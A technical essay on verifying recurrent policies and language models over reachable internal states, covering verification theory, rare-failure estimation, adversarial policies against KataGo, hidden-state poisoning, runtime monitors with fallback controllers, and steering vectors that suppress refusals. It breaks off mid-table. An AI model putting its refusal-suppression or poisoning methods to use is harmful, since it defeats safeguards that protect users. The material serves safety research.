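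The proof still lets the hidden state take any value in the box, so it doesn't show how hard it is to find the reachable values. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies that problem for ReLU networks with only four units per layer. The network's output becomes its next input, with no new observations between steps. Deciding whether any starting point in one box leads to another box within a modest number of steps is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a 3-SAT formula has a solution. If the step limit can be extremely large, the problem is NEXP-complete, which is provably harder. With no limit, it is undecidable.

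The proof makes the network simulate an arbitrary computer program. It stores the program's memory as a number in base 4 that uses only the digits 1 and 3. The set of such numbers has zero volume, so almost every starting point in the box does not encode a valid memory. The fourth unit therefore sets a permanent flag as soon as the network reads an invalid digit, so that invalid starting points don't count as solutions.

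Counting is #P-complete even in networks with three units per layer when the input comes from a particular set of 2^n numbers, as Bournez, Cohen and colleagues prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026). They leave open whether counting in such networks is as hard over all real inputs. With one unit per layer, a computer can quickly decide whether a violation exists. Rounding the network's numbers to a few digits doesn't help in general, according to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026).

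These results make it very unlikely that anyone will find a fast, exact method that works for every network. They don't rule out exact answers for small networks, like the one for the 4×4 grid, or for networks with a convenient structure. A verifier can also enclose the violating states in a larger set and prove, say, that they take up at most 5% of the box.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues found that counting violations exactly took over three hours for networks with two inputs and didn't finish within 24 hours for networks with five. Their approximate method, CountingProVe, repeatedly cuts the input space in two and keeps one part at random. It then counts the violations in the last small piece exactly and scales the result up. The smallest result of 350 repetitions is, with 99% confidence, a lower bound on the violation rate, even if the cuts are badly chosen. Counting safe inputs in the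 same way gives an upper bound. For a network with a true rate of 55.22%, the method took 34 minutes to produce a range of 54.13% to 57.5%.

Plain random sampling can take much less computation than CountingProVe. On five collision-avoidance networks that never violated the rule being checked, CountingProVe took about three and a half hours per network to find upper bounds on the violation rate of between 2.26% and 2.88%. About 200 random inputs without a violation would give a bound of 2.26% with the same confidence. #P-hardness therefore doesn't prevent estimating the rate to within a percentage point or so. With a recurrent policy, the difficulty is drawing the random samples from the reachable states.

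### The volume of a list of points

The objections to the theorem in this part and the next are my own, based on the published figures. The theorem guarantees an estimate close to the volume of the reachable violating states divided by the volume of the whole box. But with finitely many observations, a fixed starting state and a deterministic update, only finitely many hidden states are reachable at each step. The set of states reachable over all steps is therefore countable and has zero volume.

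The quantity in the theorem is therefore zero for every policy, including one that hits an obstacle whenever it can, so a program that always outputs "0%" would meet the requirement.

A useful violation rate needs a different measure. It could count each reachable state once, as in the sixteen-state example, or weight each one by how often the policy enters it. RNN-ProVe's classifier also accepts states near the reachable ones, so each reachable state becomes a small region. The violation rate then depends on the widths of these regions, which the classifier's training doesn't set deliberately. Suppose a policy with 4 hidden units has two reachable states, one of which violates the rule. If both regions have the same width, the violation rate is 50%. If the safe region is twice as wide, it has 2^4 = 16 times the volume, and the rate falls to 1/17, or about 6%. With 12 units, the same difference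 in width would reduce the rate to about 0.02%.

The accepted regions also appear to be very large for something meant to approximate a thin surface. The classifier accepted about 12.7% of the random hidden states on both the 4×4 grid (4 units) and the 16×16 grid (12 units). In 12 dimensions, a cube with that share of the volume covers 84% of each unit's range.

### How far classifier errors can move the rate

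The theorem's proof also treats two different percentages as the same. RNN-ProVe computes violations as a share of the accepted states, while the theorem uses their share of the whole box. On the 4×4 grid, the classifier accepted 127,359 of a million random states, and 1.42% of the accepted states violated the rule, which is 0.18% of the million. The gap of 1.24 percentage points is larger than the published margin of 1.00.

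Developers need the percentage of accepted states, because the other one treats every rejected state as harmless. But the proof's limit on classifier errors works only for the whole box. Write e for the probability that the classifier is wrong about a random hidden state, and a for the share of states it accepts. Its errors can change the violating share of the whole box by at most e, but they can change the violation rate among accepted states by up to

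e / a

This happens, for example, if every truly reachable state is safe and every wrongly accepted state violates the rule, because the correct rate is then 0 but the reported rate is e/a. On the 16×16 grid, the classifier was 98.36% accurate (e = 0.0164) and accepted 12.7% of the states (a = 0.127), so the reported rate could be off by 0.0164/0.127, or about 13 percentage points. The published margin for all sources of error together is 2.61 points.

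The error can also make the policy look safer than it is. If the classifier's only mistakes were rejecting violating states that the policy can reach, the true violation rate on this grid would be about 12%, rather than the reported 0.79%.

The three published margins fit a calculation that assumes equal numbers of held-out pairs and accepted states, and a failure probability of 0.005 for each of the margin's two parts, the classifier part and the sampling part. The last column below divides the classifier part by a and leaves the sampling part unchanged.

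| Grid | Share of the box accepted | Violation rate, accepted states | Violations as a share of the box | Published margin (points) | Recalculated margin (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4×4 | 12.7% | 1.42% | 0.18% | 1.00 | 4.5 |
| 8×8 | 11.0% | 13.37% | 1.47% | 1.05 | 5.3 |
| 16×16 | 12.7% | 0.79% | 0.10% | 2.61 | 17.2 |

With the wider margins, the upper ends for the 4×4 and 8×8 grids are about 6% and 19%, still below the unrestricted check's rates of 23.87% and 21.24%. On the 16×16 grid, the fall from 4.94% looked certain with the published margin, but a rise is possible with the recalculated one.

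Even the wider margins assume that the classifier is as accurate on random hidden states as on the held-out pairs. Marzari and Marchesini needed examples of unreachable states as well as recorded ones to train it, since otherwise a classifier that accepted everything would score 100%. They describe an 80–20 split between training and test data but don't explain how they made the unreachable examples.

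Hidden states drawn at random and labelled unreachable can't have made up much of the test data for the 4×4 grid. The classifier accepts 12.7% of random states, so it would have got 12.7% of these examples wrong, but its measured error was only 0.03%. The unreachable examples may instead have been recorded hidden states paired with the wrong situations. A classifier could be nearly perfect on such pairs and still do much worse on the random states it has to filter later.

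The best reply to these doubts is that on the 4×4 grid, where Marzari and Marchesini could check the method, the learned reachable set gave almost the same violation rate as the exact one. The rate would shift by e/a only if the mistakes fell almost entirely on violating states or almost entirely on safe ones, and there is no particular reason to expect that. If all the mistakes on the 16×16 grid were wrongly accepted states that violated the rule at the average rate of 4.94%, the true rate would be about 0.17% instead of 0.79%, a difference of less than one percentage point. Three classifiers trained from different random starting weights also gave nearly the same violation rates, although they presumably learned from the same recordings and would share any gaps in them.

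I take this as reasonable evidence that the estimates are close on small grids, but they don't come with the theorem's guarantee.

A better guarantee would limit the classifier's mistakes as a share of the set it returns. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) gives such a guarantee for a related problem, learning the region of inputs on which a network without memory is unsafe. With a chosen confidence, at most a fraction ε of the returned region is wrong, and the region covers at least a chosen fraction of the true one. Both conditions would matter for reachable states. If the returned set contained no wrong states but covered only 90% of the reachable ones, the missing 10% could all be violations, and the true violation rate could be up to 10 percentage points higher than the rate in the returned set.

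The same guarantee would be hard to obtain for hidden states. Running the network on an input shows whether it is unsafe, but there is no such quick test for whether a hidden state is reachable, because someone would have to find a history that leads to it.

### Reachable states that training never visited

Marzari and Marchesini write that exploration during training covered the hidden states sufficiently and that their guarantee accounts for coverage, but no term in the theorem measures coverage. The held-out pairs come from the same recordings as the training pairs, so a reachable state that training never visited is missing from both. The classifier may reject such a state without affecting the measured error.

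The success on the 4×4 grid is only weak evidence that an estimated reachable set can be trusted, because training can easily try everything on a grid that small. If we ignore obstacles, there are 20 shortest routes from corner to corner on the 4×4 grid, 3,432 on the 8×8 grid and about 155 million on the 16×16 grid. Each route can leave the policy with a different memory.

However, the finished policy may use hardly any of these routes. If the obstacles stay in place, every move succeeds, and the policy always picks the action it rates highest, it follows a single route and has one hidden state per step. In that case, the amount of exploration in training largely determines which states count as reachable. Marzari and Marchesini don't compare that amount with the noise expected in use.

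Developers can estimate how much their recordings miss with a rule developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 50 of 1,000 independent recorded runs have a history that no other run shares, about 5% of further runs will have a history that hasn't been recorded yet. The estimate covers how common the missing histories are but not how dangerous they are, so those 5% of runs could contain every violation.

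### Counting states is different from counting failures

Marzari and Marchesini describe the violation rate as the probability that the policy misbehaves. This is correct only if all parts of the accepted set are equally likely to occur.

Suppose the delivery robot almost always reaches the top of the stairs with m near 0, but once in a million arrivals a recording error leaves m near 1. If the classifier accepts an equally wide region around each value, the violation rate is 50%, although the robot falls only once in a million arrivals. The rate can also be far too low. If the classifier accepts 100 equally large regions and only one contains violations, the rate is 1%, even if half of all arrivals are in that region and the robot therefore falls on half of its arrivals.

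A limit on how unevenly the states occur would connect the two numbers. If no accepted state is more than k times as likely in use as under even sampling, then

failure frequency ≤ k × violation rate

In the example with 100 regions, k is about 50, which gives the correct limit of 50%. But finding k requires knowing how often each state occurs, and developers who know that can calculate the failure frequency directly. Developers can more simply report how often whole runs of the finished policy fail, next to the rate from RNN-ProVe. A large gap between the two would show that violations are concentrated in unusually common or unusually rare states.

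### Failures too rare to sample

Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long runs as an open problem for the whole field. Suppose a policy has a 0.0001 chance of a forbidden action at each decision. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 of them is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

A robot that makes ten decisions per second reaches 10,000 decisions in about 17 minutes. Real decisions within a run share a memory, so failures may cluster. The average number of failures is then the same, but fewer runs contain any.

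To estimate such a rate to within half its size with 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

ln(2/0.01) / (2 · 0.00005²) ≈ 1.06 billion samples

The Chernoff bound, which accounts for the low rate, requires only 3 · ln(200) / (0.0001 · 0.5²), or about 640,000 samples. RNN-ProVe could easily test that many.

The classifier is the main obstacle. When it accepts 12.7% of random states, its error would have to be below about 0.0006% to guarantee that its mistakes change the rate by less than 0.00005, but the lowest error measured on any of the three grids is 0.01%.

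Researchers who work on language models have recently developed ways to estimate rare failures that take less computation and don't need such a classifier. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show how easily a short test misses these failures. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers per request, that share had risen to 74.0%, counting every request that received at least one harmful answer.

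Importance sampling can estimate how often a model gives harmful answers using fewer samples. It draws answers from a version of the model altered to make harmful ones more common, then weights each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. On average, the weighted result equals the original model's failure probability. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around 0.0001.

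The same approach could work for the delivery robot. Suppose it records a turn wrongly once in 10,000 trips and then always falls down the stairs. A simulator could make the error happen on half of simulated trips and give each of those trips a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Half the simulated trips then end in a fall, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001, the true probability of a fall from this error. This method requires knowing the real probability of the recording error, and a model of the building that leaves the error out would give an estimate of zero.

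*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and shifts effort toward partly finished answers that look dangerous. For the robot, the simulator might start 1,000 trips, each with a weight of 0.001. Halfway through, 10 trips with a combined weight of 0.01 have a value of m that looks dangerous. The simulator replaces them with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.01 / 500 = 0.00002, and continues fewer of the ordinary trips. If 5 of the copies end in a fall and no ordinary trip does, the estimated probability of a fall is 5 × 0.00002 = 0.0001.

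Liu, Didier and colleagues use the model's internal representations to judge which partial answers look promising. They prove that the estimate is correct on average even when these judgements are poor, though poor judgements make individual estimates less precise. In RNN-ProVe, by contrast, a classifier that wrongly accepts or rejects hidden states can bias the result, and more samples won't correct the bias. Liu, Didier and colleagues' method also copies partial runs, so every hidden state in its sample was reached in a real run. But a single estimate can still be zero if none of the copies finds the failure.

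*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) samples a language model's internal activations directly, which is closer to what RNN-ProVe does. The method fits a simple probability distribution to recorded activations, then searches it in stages for activations that trigger a rare output. In tests on small models, with output probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, this avoided many of the zero estimates that searches through text produced. But it severely underestimated some probabilities, which the paper attributes to a poor match between the fitted distribution and the real activations. The paper also warns that the most extreme sampled activations may not correspond to any text, and it describes the estimates as diagnostic evidence that developers should check against real inputs.

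## Whether the reachable set stays the same in use

Every reachable set, proved or estimated, depends on the conditions under which it was worked out. The delivery robot's memory unit m is always 0 at the top of the stairs because the robot can only get there by turning west. If the building's owners cut a doorway between the two corridors, the robot can turn east, go through the doorway and arrive at the stairs with m = 1. Its weights and starting state haven't changed, but it is now in a state that the verifier excluded, and it moves forward. Carrying the robot from one corridor to the other can cause the same accident, as can an electrical fault that turns the stored 0 into a 1.

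A proof over all possible internal states would still hold in all three cases, but a result limited to the reachable states does not cover the new ones. Training also did little to make the policy behave well in these new states, since its reward never depended on them.

### Starting where the policy would never go

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how a policy behaves in states it doesn't reach in its own runs. They used Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along the lines of a grid, avoids five enemies and earns points for each new line segment covered. The policy receives the current screen and the three before it, so its memory consists of these four screens rather than a hidden state.

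Witty and colleagues call a state on-policy if the trained policy enters it from the normal start, off-policy if only some other policy would enter it, and unreachable if it is valid in the game but no policy can reach it. They use "reachable" more broadly than a verifier would. Someone verifying this one policy would check only the on-policy states.

To create off-policy states, they let a human or a different trained agent play for 100 to 900 steps before handing over control, or made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions. To create unreachable states, they built an editable version of the game. They removed enemies or shifted one along its path, added a line segment, marked up to four segments as already filled, or moved the player's starting position.

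In one example, filling a single segment cut the agent's reward by a factor of about ten, although it left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. With filled segments or a new starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without covering a single segment. These situations weren't especially hard, since agents trained on them from the beginning earned 77% (filled segments) and 90% (new starting positions) of what the normal agent earned in the normal game. The normal agent also overestimated its future reward in off-policy and unreachable states, so its estimates would not have revealed the problem.

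When training was made more varied by starting each game with 50 random actions, the agent scored almost twice as much after human play and in the edited games. A possible explanation, from *Explore-Go* (2024), is that a policy trained on few states can come to rely on accidental correlations, such as with the background colour, and that these become less useful across a wider range of states. The exploration that RNN-ProVe uses to broaden its recordings may therefore also improve the policy's behaviour outside them.

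Those 2018 results come from one game, but researchers are still working on the same problem, which So and colleagues trace to a mismatch between safety and the usual training objective. Reinforcement learning maximises the average return over a chosen distribution of situations, so a policy can do badly in unlikely situations where it could have stayed safe. Their training method searches for starting conditions that are difficult but survivable, and the resulting policies covered over 50% more of the challenging conditions than policies from the best earlier method.

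### Opponents who choose the positions

An opponent, unlike a changing building, can look for a policy's weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself, so it trained mostly on positions that arise when two copies of KataGo play each other. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, but it couldn't read the weights and had to play by the normal rules.

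The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then to capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. KataGo's strength depends on its number of visits, which is roughly how many positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. The attacker otherwise plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

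In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the later experiments, KataGo's developer explains that such rings are too rare in self-play for KataGo to learn them well. This is a serious problem for probabilistic guarantees. Suppose fresh self-play games show that at most 1% leave the recorded set of positions. That bound is correct for self-play, but an opponent who knows how to leave the set can do so in nearly every game.

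In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include a small share of games that start from ring positions. The original attacker lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They attacked later KataGo networks that had trained on more ring positions. They also trained a KataGo network and an attacker in alternation for nine rounds. Finally, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, to test whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional design, which combines information from small patches of the board. Newly trained attackers beat all three defences. The table combines these results with those of Wang, Gleave and colleagues. The 27% comes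 from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Program attacked | Attacker's win rate (visits per move by the program attacked) |
| --- | --- |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 97.3% (4,096); 72% (10 million) |
| KataGo May 2023, some training on rings | 47% (4,096); 17.5% (100,000) |
| KataGo December 2023, more training on rings | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo May 2024, more again | 56% (65,536) |
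| After nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 42% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | 78% (65,536) |

The percentages depend on how long each attacker trained, so they don't rank the defences exactly. The defences still made attacks harder, especially when the program searched more. With enough search, the program that went through nine rounds beat nearly every attacker it had trained against, but it lost to unfamiliar attackers, most of which used new variants of the ring.

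Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of the same program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods of this kind made policies harder to exploit in its test game, but a new opponent trained against each finished policy still won more than half the time. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) starts self-play from a wider range of states. In difficult versions of the card game Goofspiel, where ordinary self-play stalled, this produced policies much harder to exploit. In some games, though, changing the starting states changes which strategy is best, so the policy learns the wrong one.

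The KataGo results are about board positions, not hidden states. KataGo's network has no recurrent memory and computes its activations afresh for each position, but an unusual position can still produce unusual activations. Wang, Gleave and colleagues compared two positions that differ only by the stone that determines whether the ring is complete. The activations were similar in layer 25, but a few groups of units in layer 26 differed sharply, and training on ring positions changed the same groups. The comparison doesn't show whether self-play ever produces such activations.

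An opponent can influence a recurrent policy more directly, because the opponent's moves are among the observations that update the hidden state. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) finds that certain inputs can overwrite a recurrent language model's hidden state, making it lose information about earlier text. A reachable set estimated from self-play therefore covers only opponents who play like the policy. To cover other opponents, a verifier has to allow every legal move at every step, which can make the set much larger.

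### When hardware corrupts the memory

A hardware fault can produce a hidden state that no sequence of observations leads to. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes faults in the weights from faults in the temporary values that a network computes. A fault in the hidden state changes only h, so a proof over the whole box still holds if the new h is in the box. The proof no longer applies after a weight fault, because that changes the function f(h, o).

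If a hardware fault flips one bit of a value in a GRU's internal state, the new value may be far outside the box, where every value lies between −1 and 1. Many neural networks store numbers in a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Flipping the sign bit of 0.5 gives −0.5, which is still in the box, but flipping the highest exponent bit gives about 1.7 · 10^38. Developers can restore the guarantee for the box by clipping every value to [−1, 1] before the policy uses it.

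Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, simulated bit flips in policies that cross a grid or fly a drone through indoor spaces. On the grid, a fault that affected only one step made almost no difference, because the policy could correct one wrong move later. A fault that stayed in memory for the whole run did much more harm. Temporary faults in the drone network's weights shortened flights more than those in its activations, because the network uses each weight many times on every image. Permanent faults in the activations made the task impossible.

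These policies have no recurrent memory and recompute their activations at every step, so a brief fault in an activation soon disappears. In a recurrent policy, the corrupted hidden state feeds into the next update, and the error lasts as long as the network retains it. The small network whose output is always zero would keep a stray 10 forever. The delivery robot must store m from the turn to the stairs, so a flip anywhere along the west corridor can cause a fall. The reassuring result for one-step faults may therefore not apply to recurrent policies.

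*Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems* (2021) included an LSTM, a recurrent network similar to a GRU. Random single-bit hardware errors affected three other networks about five to seven times as often as the LSTM. The paper attributes this to the LSTM's small size, because it used less storage and computation. If so, the result is not evidence that a hidden state tolerates a fault that hits it.

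Error-correcting memory can repair many bit flips, so *ReaLM* (2025) treats faults in stored data as a solved problem. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that this memory typically can't correct several flipped bits at once. Wan and colleagues add that it takes extra hardware and energy, which small devices such as drones can rarely spare.

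### Proving safety inside a region and monitoring it

Developers can accept that the reachable set may grow, as long as they notice when it does. Cheng and colleagues used this idea for Audi's steering network, where the proof covers a region of recorded neuron values and a monitor warns when the values leave it. For a recurrent policy and a rule about a particular observation o, the method could work like this:

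1. Record hidden states from test runs and enclose them in a region R.
2. Prove that f(h, o) > 0 for every h in R.
3. In use, after each update of the hidden state and before the next action, check whether h is in R.
4. If it is, let the policy act. Otherwise, hand over to a fallback controller.

The proof doesn't require R to contain every reachable state, because the policy never acts on a state outside R. In the sixteen-state example with the moving 1, R could be the four states with exactly one unit on. A faulty reset to 1100 would put the policy outside R, and the fallback would take over before the first action.

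A smaller R makes the proof easier, but if R is very small, the fallback is in control much of the time. When R is the whole box, the monitor never intervenes, but many policies fail the strict proof this requires. Audi's region came from driving on one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in different weather and lanes, so driving on another road could trigger many warnings.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, measured this compromise in image classifiers. For each correctly classified training image, they recorded which units in a layer near the output were on. In use, the monitor flags an image if its pattern matches none of the patterns recorded for the class the network picks. Developers can loosen the monitor by letting a pattern differ from a recorded one in a few units. The table shows the results for handwritten digits, where the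 network misclassified 1.19% of the test images. The last two columns follow from that error rate and the other figures.

| Units that may differ | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that were misclassified | Share of all errors flagged | Share of correct images flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |

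A robot makes many decisions, so even a low false-alarm rate could be a nuisance. At ten decisions per second, false alarms would interrupt the robot about every 25 seconds on average at the loosest setting and about every 1.5 seconds at the strictest. They would probably come in clusters, though, because consecutive images are similar.

The missed errors are a problem here because nobody had proved anything about the recorded patterns. If the rule is proved for every state in R, the policy can't break it without first leaving R. It can still make other mistakes inside R, such as taking a long detour.

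Results from the game Amidar suggest that a network's activations can reveal when an agent is in an unfamiliar situation. Witty and colleagues compared the last layer's activations during tests with those from training. The activations were furthest from the training ones in the tests where the agent played worst, which had filled segments or new starting positions. Monitoring this distance might therefore have caught the worst failures, although they didn't build a monitor.

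Even a perfect monitor can't undo an action, so it has to run before the policy acts. A warning that reaches a human a second later may be useless. The fallback also has to take over while recovery is still possible. If a car's hidden state leaves R only once the car is already sliding on ice, the fallback has to recover from the slide. Developers would have to show that the fallback is safe in every situation where it could take over, which again requires knowledge of the environment.

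A monitor also can't detect a bad state inside the region. Suppose the delivery robot reaches the stairs through the new doorway with m = 1. Its camera image and memory are the same as on a normal trip through the east corridor, so the monitor can't distinguish the two cases. R has to include m = 1 for that image if the robot is to work in the east corridor, and the proof in step 2 then fails for the top of the stairs.

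If a hardware fault causes the wrong value, developers can detect it by checking the stored memory. The robot would save a checksum, a short number calculated from the hidden state, and recalculate it before using the state again. If the two checksums differ, something changed the memory in between, even if the new value looks normal. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) recommends checking stored values for a similar reason. It found that when a bit flips in a language model's stored internal values, the resulting wrong answers look like ordinary errors, so monitoring the outputs would miss the fault.

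A checksum doesn't catch the doorway case, because the robot stored the 1 correctly when it turned east. To catch it, the fallback needs a sensor that detects the drop.

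## Language models: activations that no prompt produces

A language model's internal states are its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text so far. In ordinary use, the weights and the text determine the activations, so the reachable ones are those that some prompt produces. Anyone who has the weights can also change the activations directly, usually by steering, which adds a chosen vector to them and leaves the weights unchanged. Adding a single vector can stop some chat models from refusing harmful requests. This may not show that users who can only type prompts are a danger, because the unsafe behaviour may depend on activations that no prompt produces.

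To compute a steering vector, researchers usually run the model on two contrasting groups of prompts, such as cheerful and gloomy ones, and subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, write the steered activation of token i as

r̃_i = F(r̃_{<i}, s_i) + λv

Steering adds λv to the output of F, the model's normal computation from the earlier activations and the current token s_i, where v is the steering vector and λ is its strength. Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, a steered activation will, with probability 1, match no prompt's activation. They conclude that unsafe behaviour under steering doesn't by itself show that a user could cause the same behaviour with a prompt.

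### Why a steered activation matches no prompt

A prompt is a string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with a maximum length, so there are finitely many prompts. They can produce only finitely many activations, which are isolated points with no volume in a continuous space of thousands of dimensions, like the reachable hidden states of a recurrent network with discrete observations. Adding a random steering vector would almost surely result in an activation that no prompt produces.

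But steering vectors aren't random. Suppose each group contained just one prompt, a in the first and b in the second. The steering vector would be r(b) − r(a), and adding it to r(a) would give r(b), which is reachable. To rule out such coincidences for larger groups, Mishra and colleagues adapt a proof from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025).

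A function is injective if no two inputs give the same output, and surjective if every possible output comes from some input. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the standard type of language model is almost surely injective, so two different prompts never give the same activation at their last token. For two prompts s and s′, the proof goes as follows:

1. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between the two activations when the model has weights θ. This function is analytic, which means that near every point it equals its own Taylor series.
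2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, if there were one weight and the two activations were θ and θ², they would be equal only at θ = 0 and θ = 1.
3. For any two prompts, one can construct weights that give them different activations, so h isn't zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore almost surely separate the two prompts.
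4. A step of gradient descent can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without volume, so the two prompts almost surely stay separate after any finite number of training steps.

There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result holds for all of them at once. It doesn't make the model strictly invertible, which would also require surjectivity. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling language models invertible only when the inputs are restricted to real ones.

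Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six models and found none among 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001.

Mishra and colleagues replace h with the distance between a steered activation for one prompt and a normal activation for another. Their first theorem covers random steering vectors, and the second covers vectors computed from two groups of at least two prompts each. The third covers a vector built to reproduce another prompt's activation at one token, and proves that the two runs almost surely differ at the next token.

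The second theorem assumes that no position contains the same token in every prompt of a group. Mishra and colleagues say this holds for all practical groups, but chat software normally wraps every prompt in the same markers, so the first token is usually identical. As written, the theorem doesn't cover this most common case. Its conclusion probably still holds, because subtracting one group's average from the other's tends to cancel the markers they share.

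The theorems also treat activations as exact real numbers, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs don't cover rounding. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activation of one token in one layer consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can take at most 2^65,536 values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or roughly 2^17, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activations. At least two of those prompts must share an activation at their last token, so strict injectivity fails on a real computer.

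Nobody is likely to find such a pair, and the problem disappears if we consider the activations of all tokens together. Each extra token multiplies the number of prompts by about 2^17 but the number of possible activation records by 2^65,536, so prompts still produce almost none of the possible records. Both papers also report the same results for models with heavily rounded weights.

### Searching for a matching prompt

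Mishra and colleagues tested three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used one steering vector to suppress refusals and another to give the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. For every steered run, they searched for a prompt that would produce the same activations without steering.

Nikolaou and colleagues' search method works because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The method tries tokens in the first position until one produces the recorded activation, keeps that token and repeats this at the next position. In tests on GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens.

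The search recovered the original prompts from normal activations in all three models, but on steered activations it failed at the first token every time. Mishra and colleagues then chose the token with the closest activation at each position. To their surprise, this usually returned the original prompt, even when the steering was strong, and the model answered it normally. They take this as a sign that no other prompt can reproduce the shift.

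Geometry gives a simpler explanation. Write r for the original token's normal activation and r′ for another token's. The squared distance from the steered activation r + v to r′ is

‖v‖² + ‖r′ − r‖² − 2v·(r′ − r)

In thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular, so the last term is small and the original token is the closest one, however long v is. For example, if v has length 10 and the two tokens are 4 apart, the steered activation is 10 from the original and about 10.8 from the other. We should therefore expect to get the original prompt back with almost any vector, even one whose effects a different prompt could reproduce.

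This search considers only prompts of the same length as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also tried much longer ones, with up to 64 examples before the request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In the other models, the distance stayed about the same or rose slightly. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the steering vector work by different mechanisms.

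Total distance is a crude test of that, because a long prompt changes activations in many ways unrelated to refusal. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the model refuses whenever the first is above 3. The normal activation is (5, 0), and steering moves it to (0, 0). A long prompt moves it to (0, 12), where the second coordinate represents the topic of the examples. The steered activation is closer to the normal one (distance 5) than to the long prompt's (distance 12), even though steering and the long prompt change the refusal coordinate identically. Researchers would have to measure distance along the directions that affect refusal to find out whether this happens in a real model.

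### The same behaviour from other activations

The theorems show that steered activations and reachable activations don't overlap. They don't show whether any reachable activation leads to unsafe behaviour, which is what a developer whose users can only type needs to know. The proof doesn't depend on how steering affects the model's answers. Even if λ is a billionth and the model behaves as it normally does, the steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's.

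An unreachable activation can also be very close to a reachable one. Suppose the steered model scores the first word of a harmful answer higher than the first word of a refusal by a margin m, and moving the activation by a distance d changes that margin by less than L·d. Every activation within

m / L

of the steered one then leads to the same choice. If a prompt's activation lies in that region, a user can get the harmful first word by typing. Mishra and colleagues leave this question of closeness to future work.

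Some ways of steering stay closer to normal activations than others. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studies simple tasks such as "What is four days after Monday?" Adding a vector moved activations along a straight line, far from those that occur naturally. Moving them instead along a curve fitted to natural activations changed the answers smoothly and in a natural order. By the argument about volume, probably no prompt produces the points on that curve exactly either, but they are much better evidence of what prompts can do than points on the line.

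Very different activations can also lead to the same text. Mishra and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B to copy an answer produced by steering. The model copied it word for word, but its activations didn't match the steered ones. This supports their theorem, as they say, but it also shows that ruling out one set of activations that leads to an output doesn't rule out the output.

Their comparison of attacks is the most useful evidence here. They gave seven models 572 harmful requests normally, with a simple text attack, and under steering. The table shows how often each model complied.

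| Model | Normally | Text attack | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
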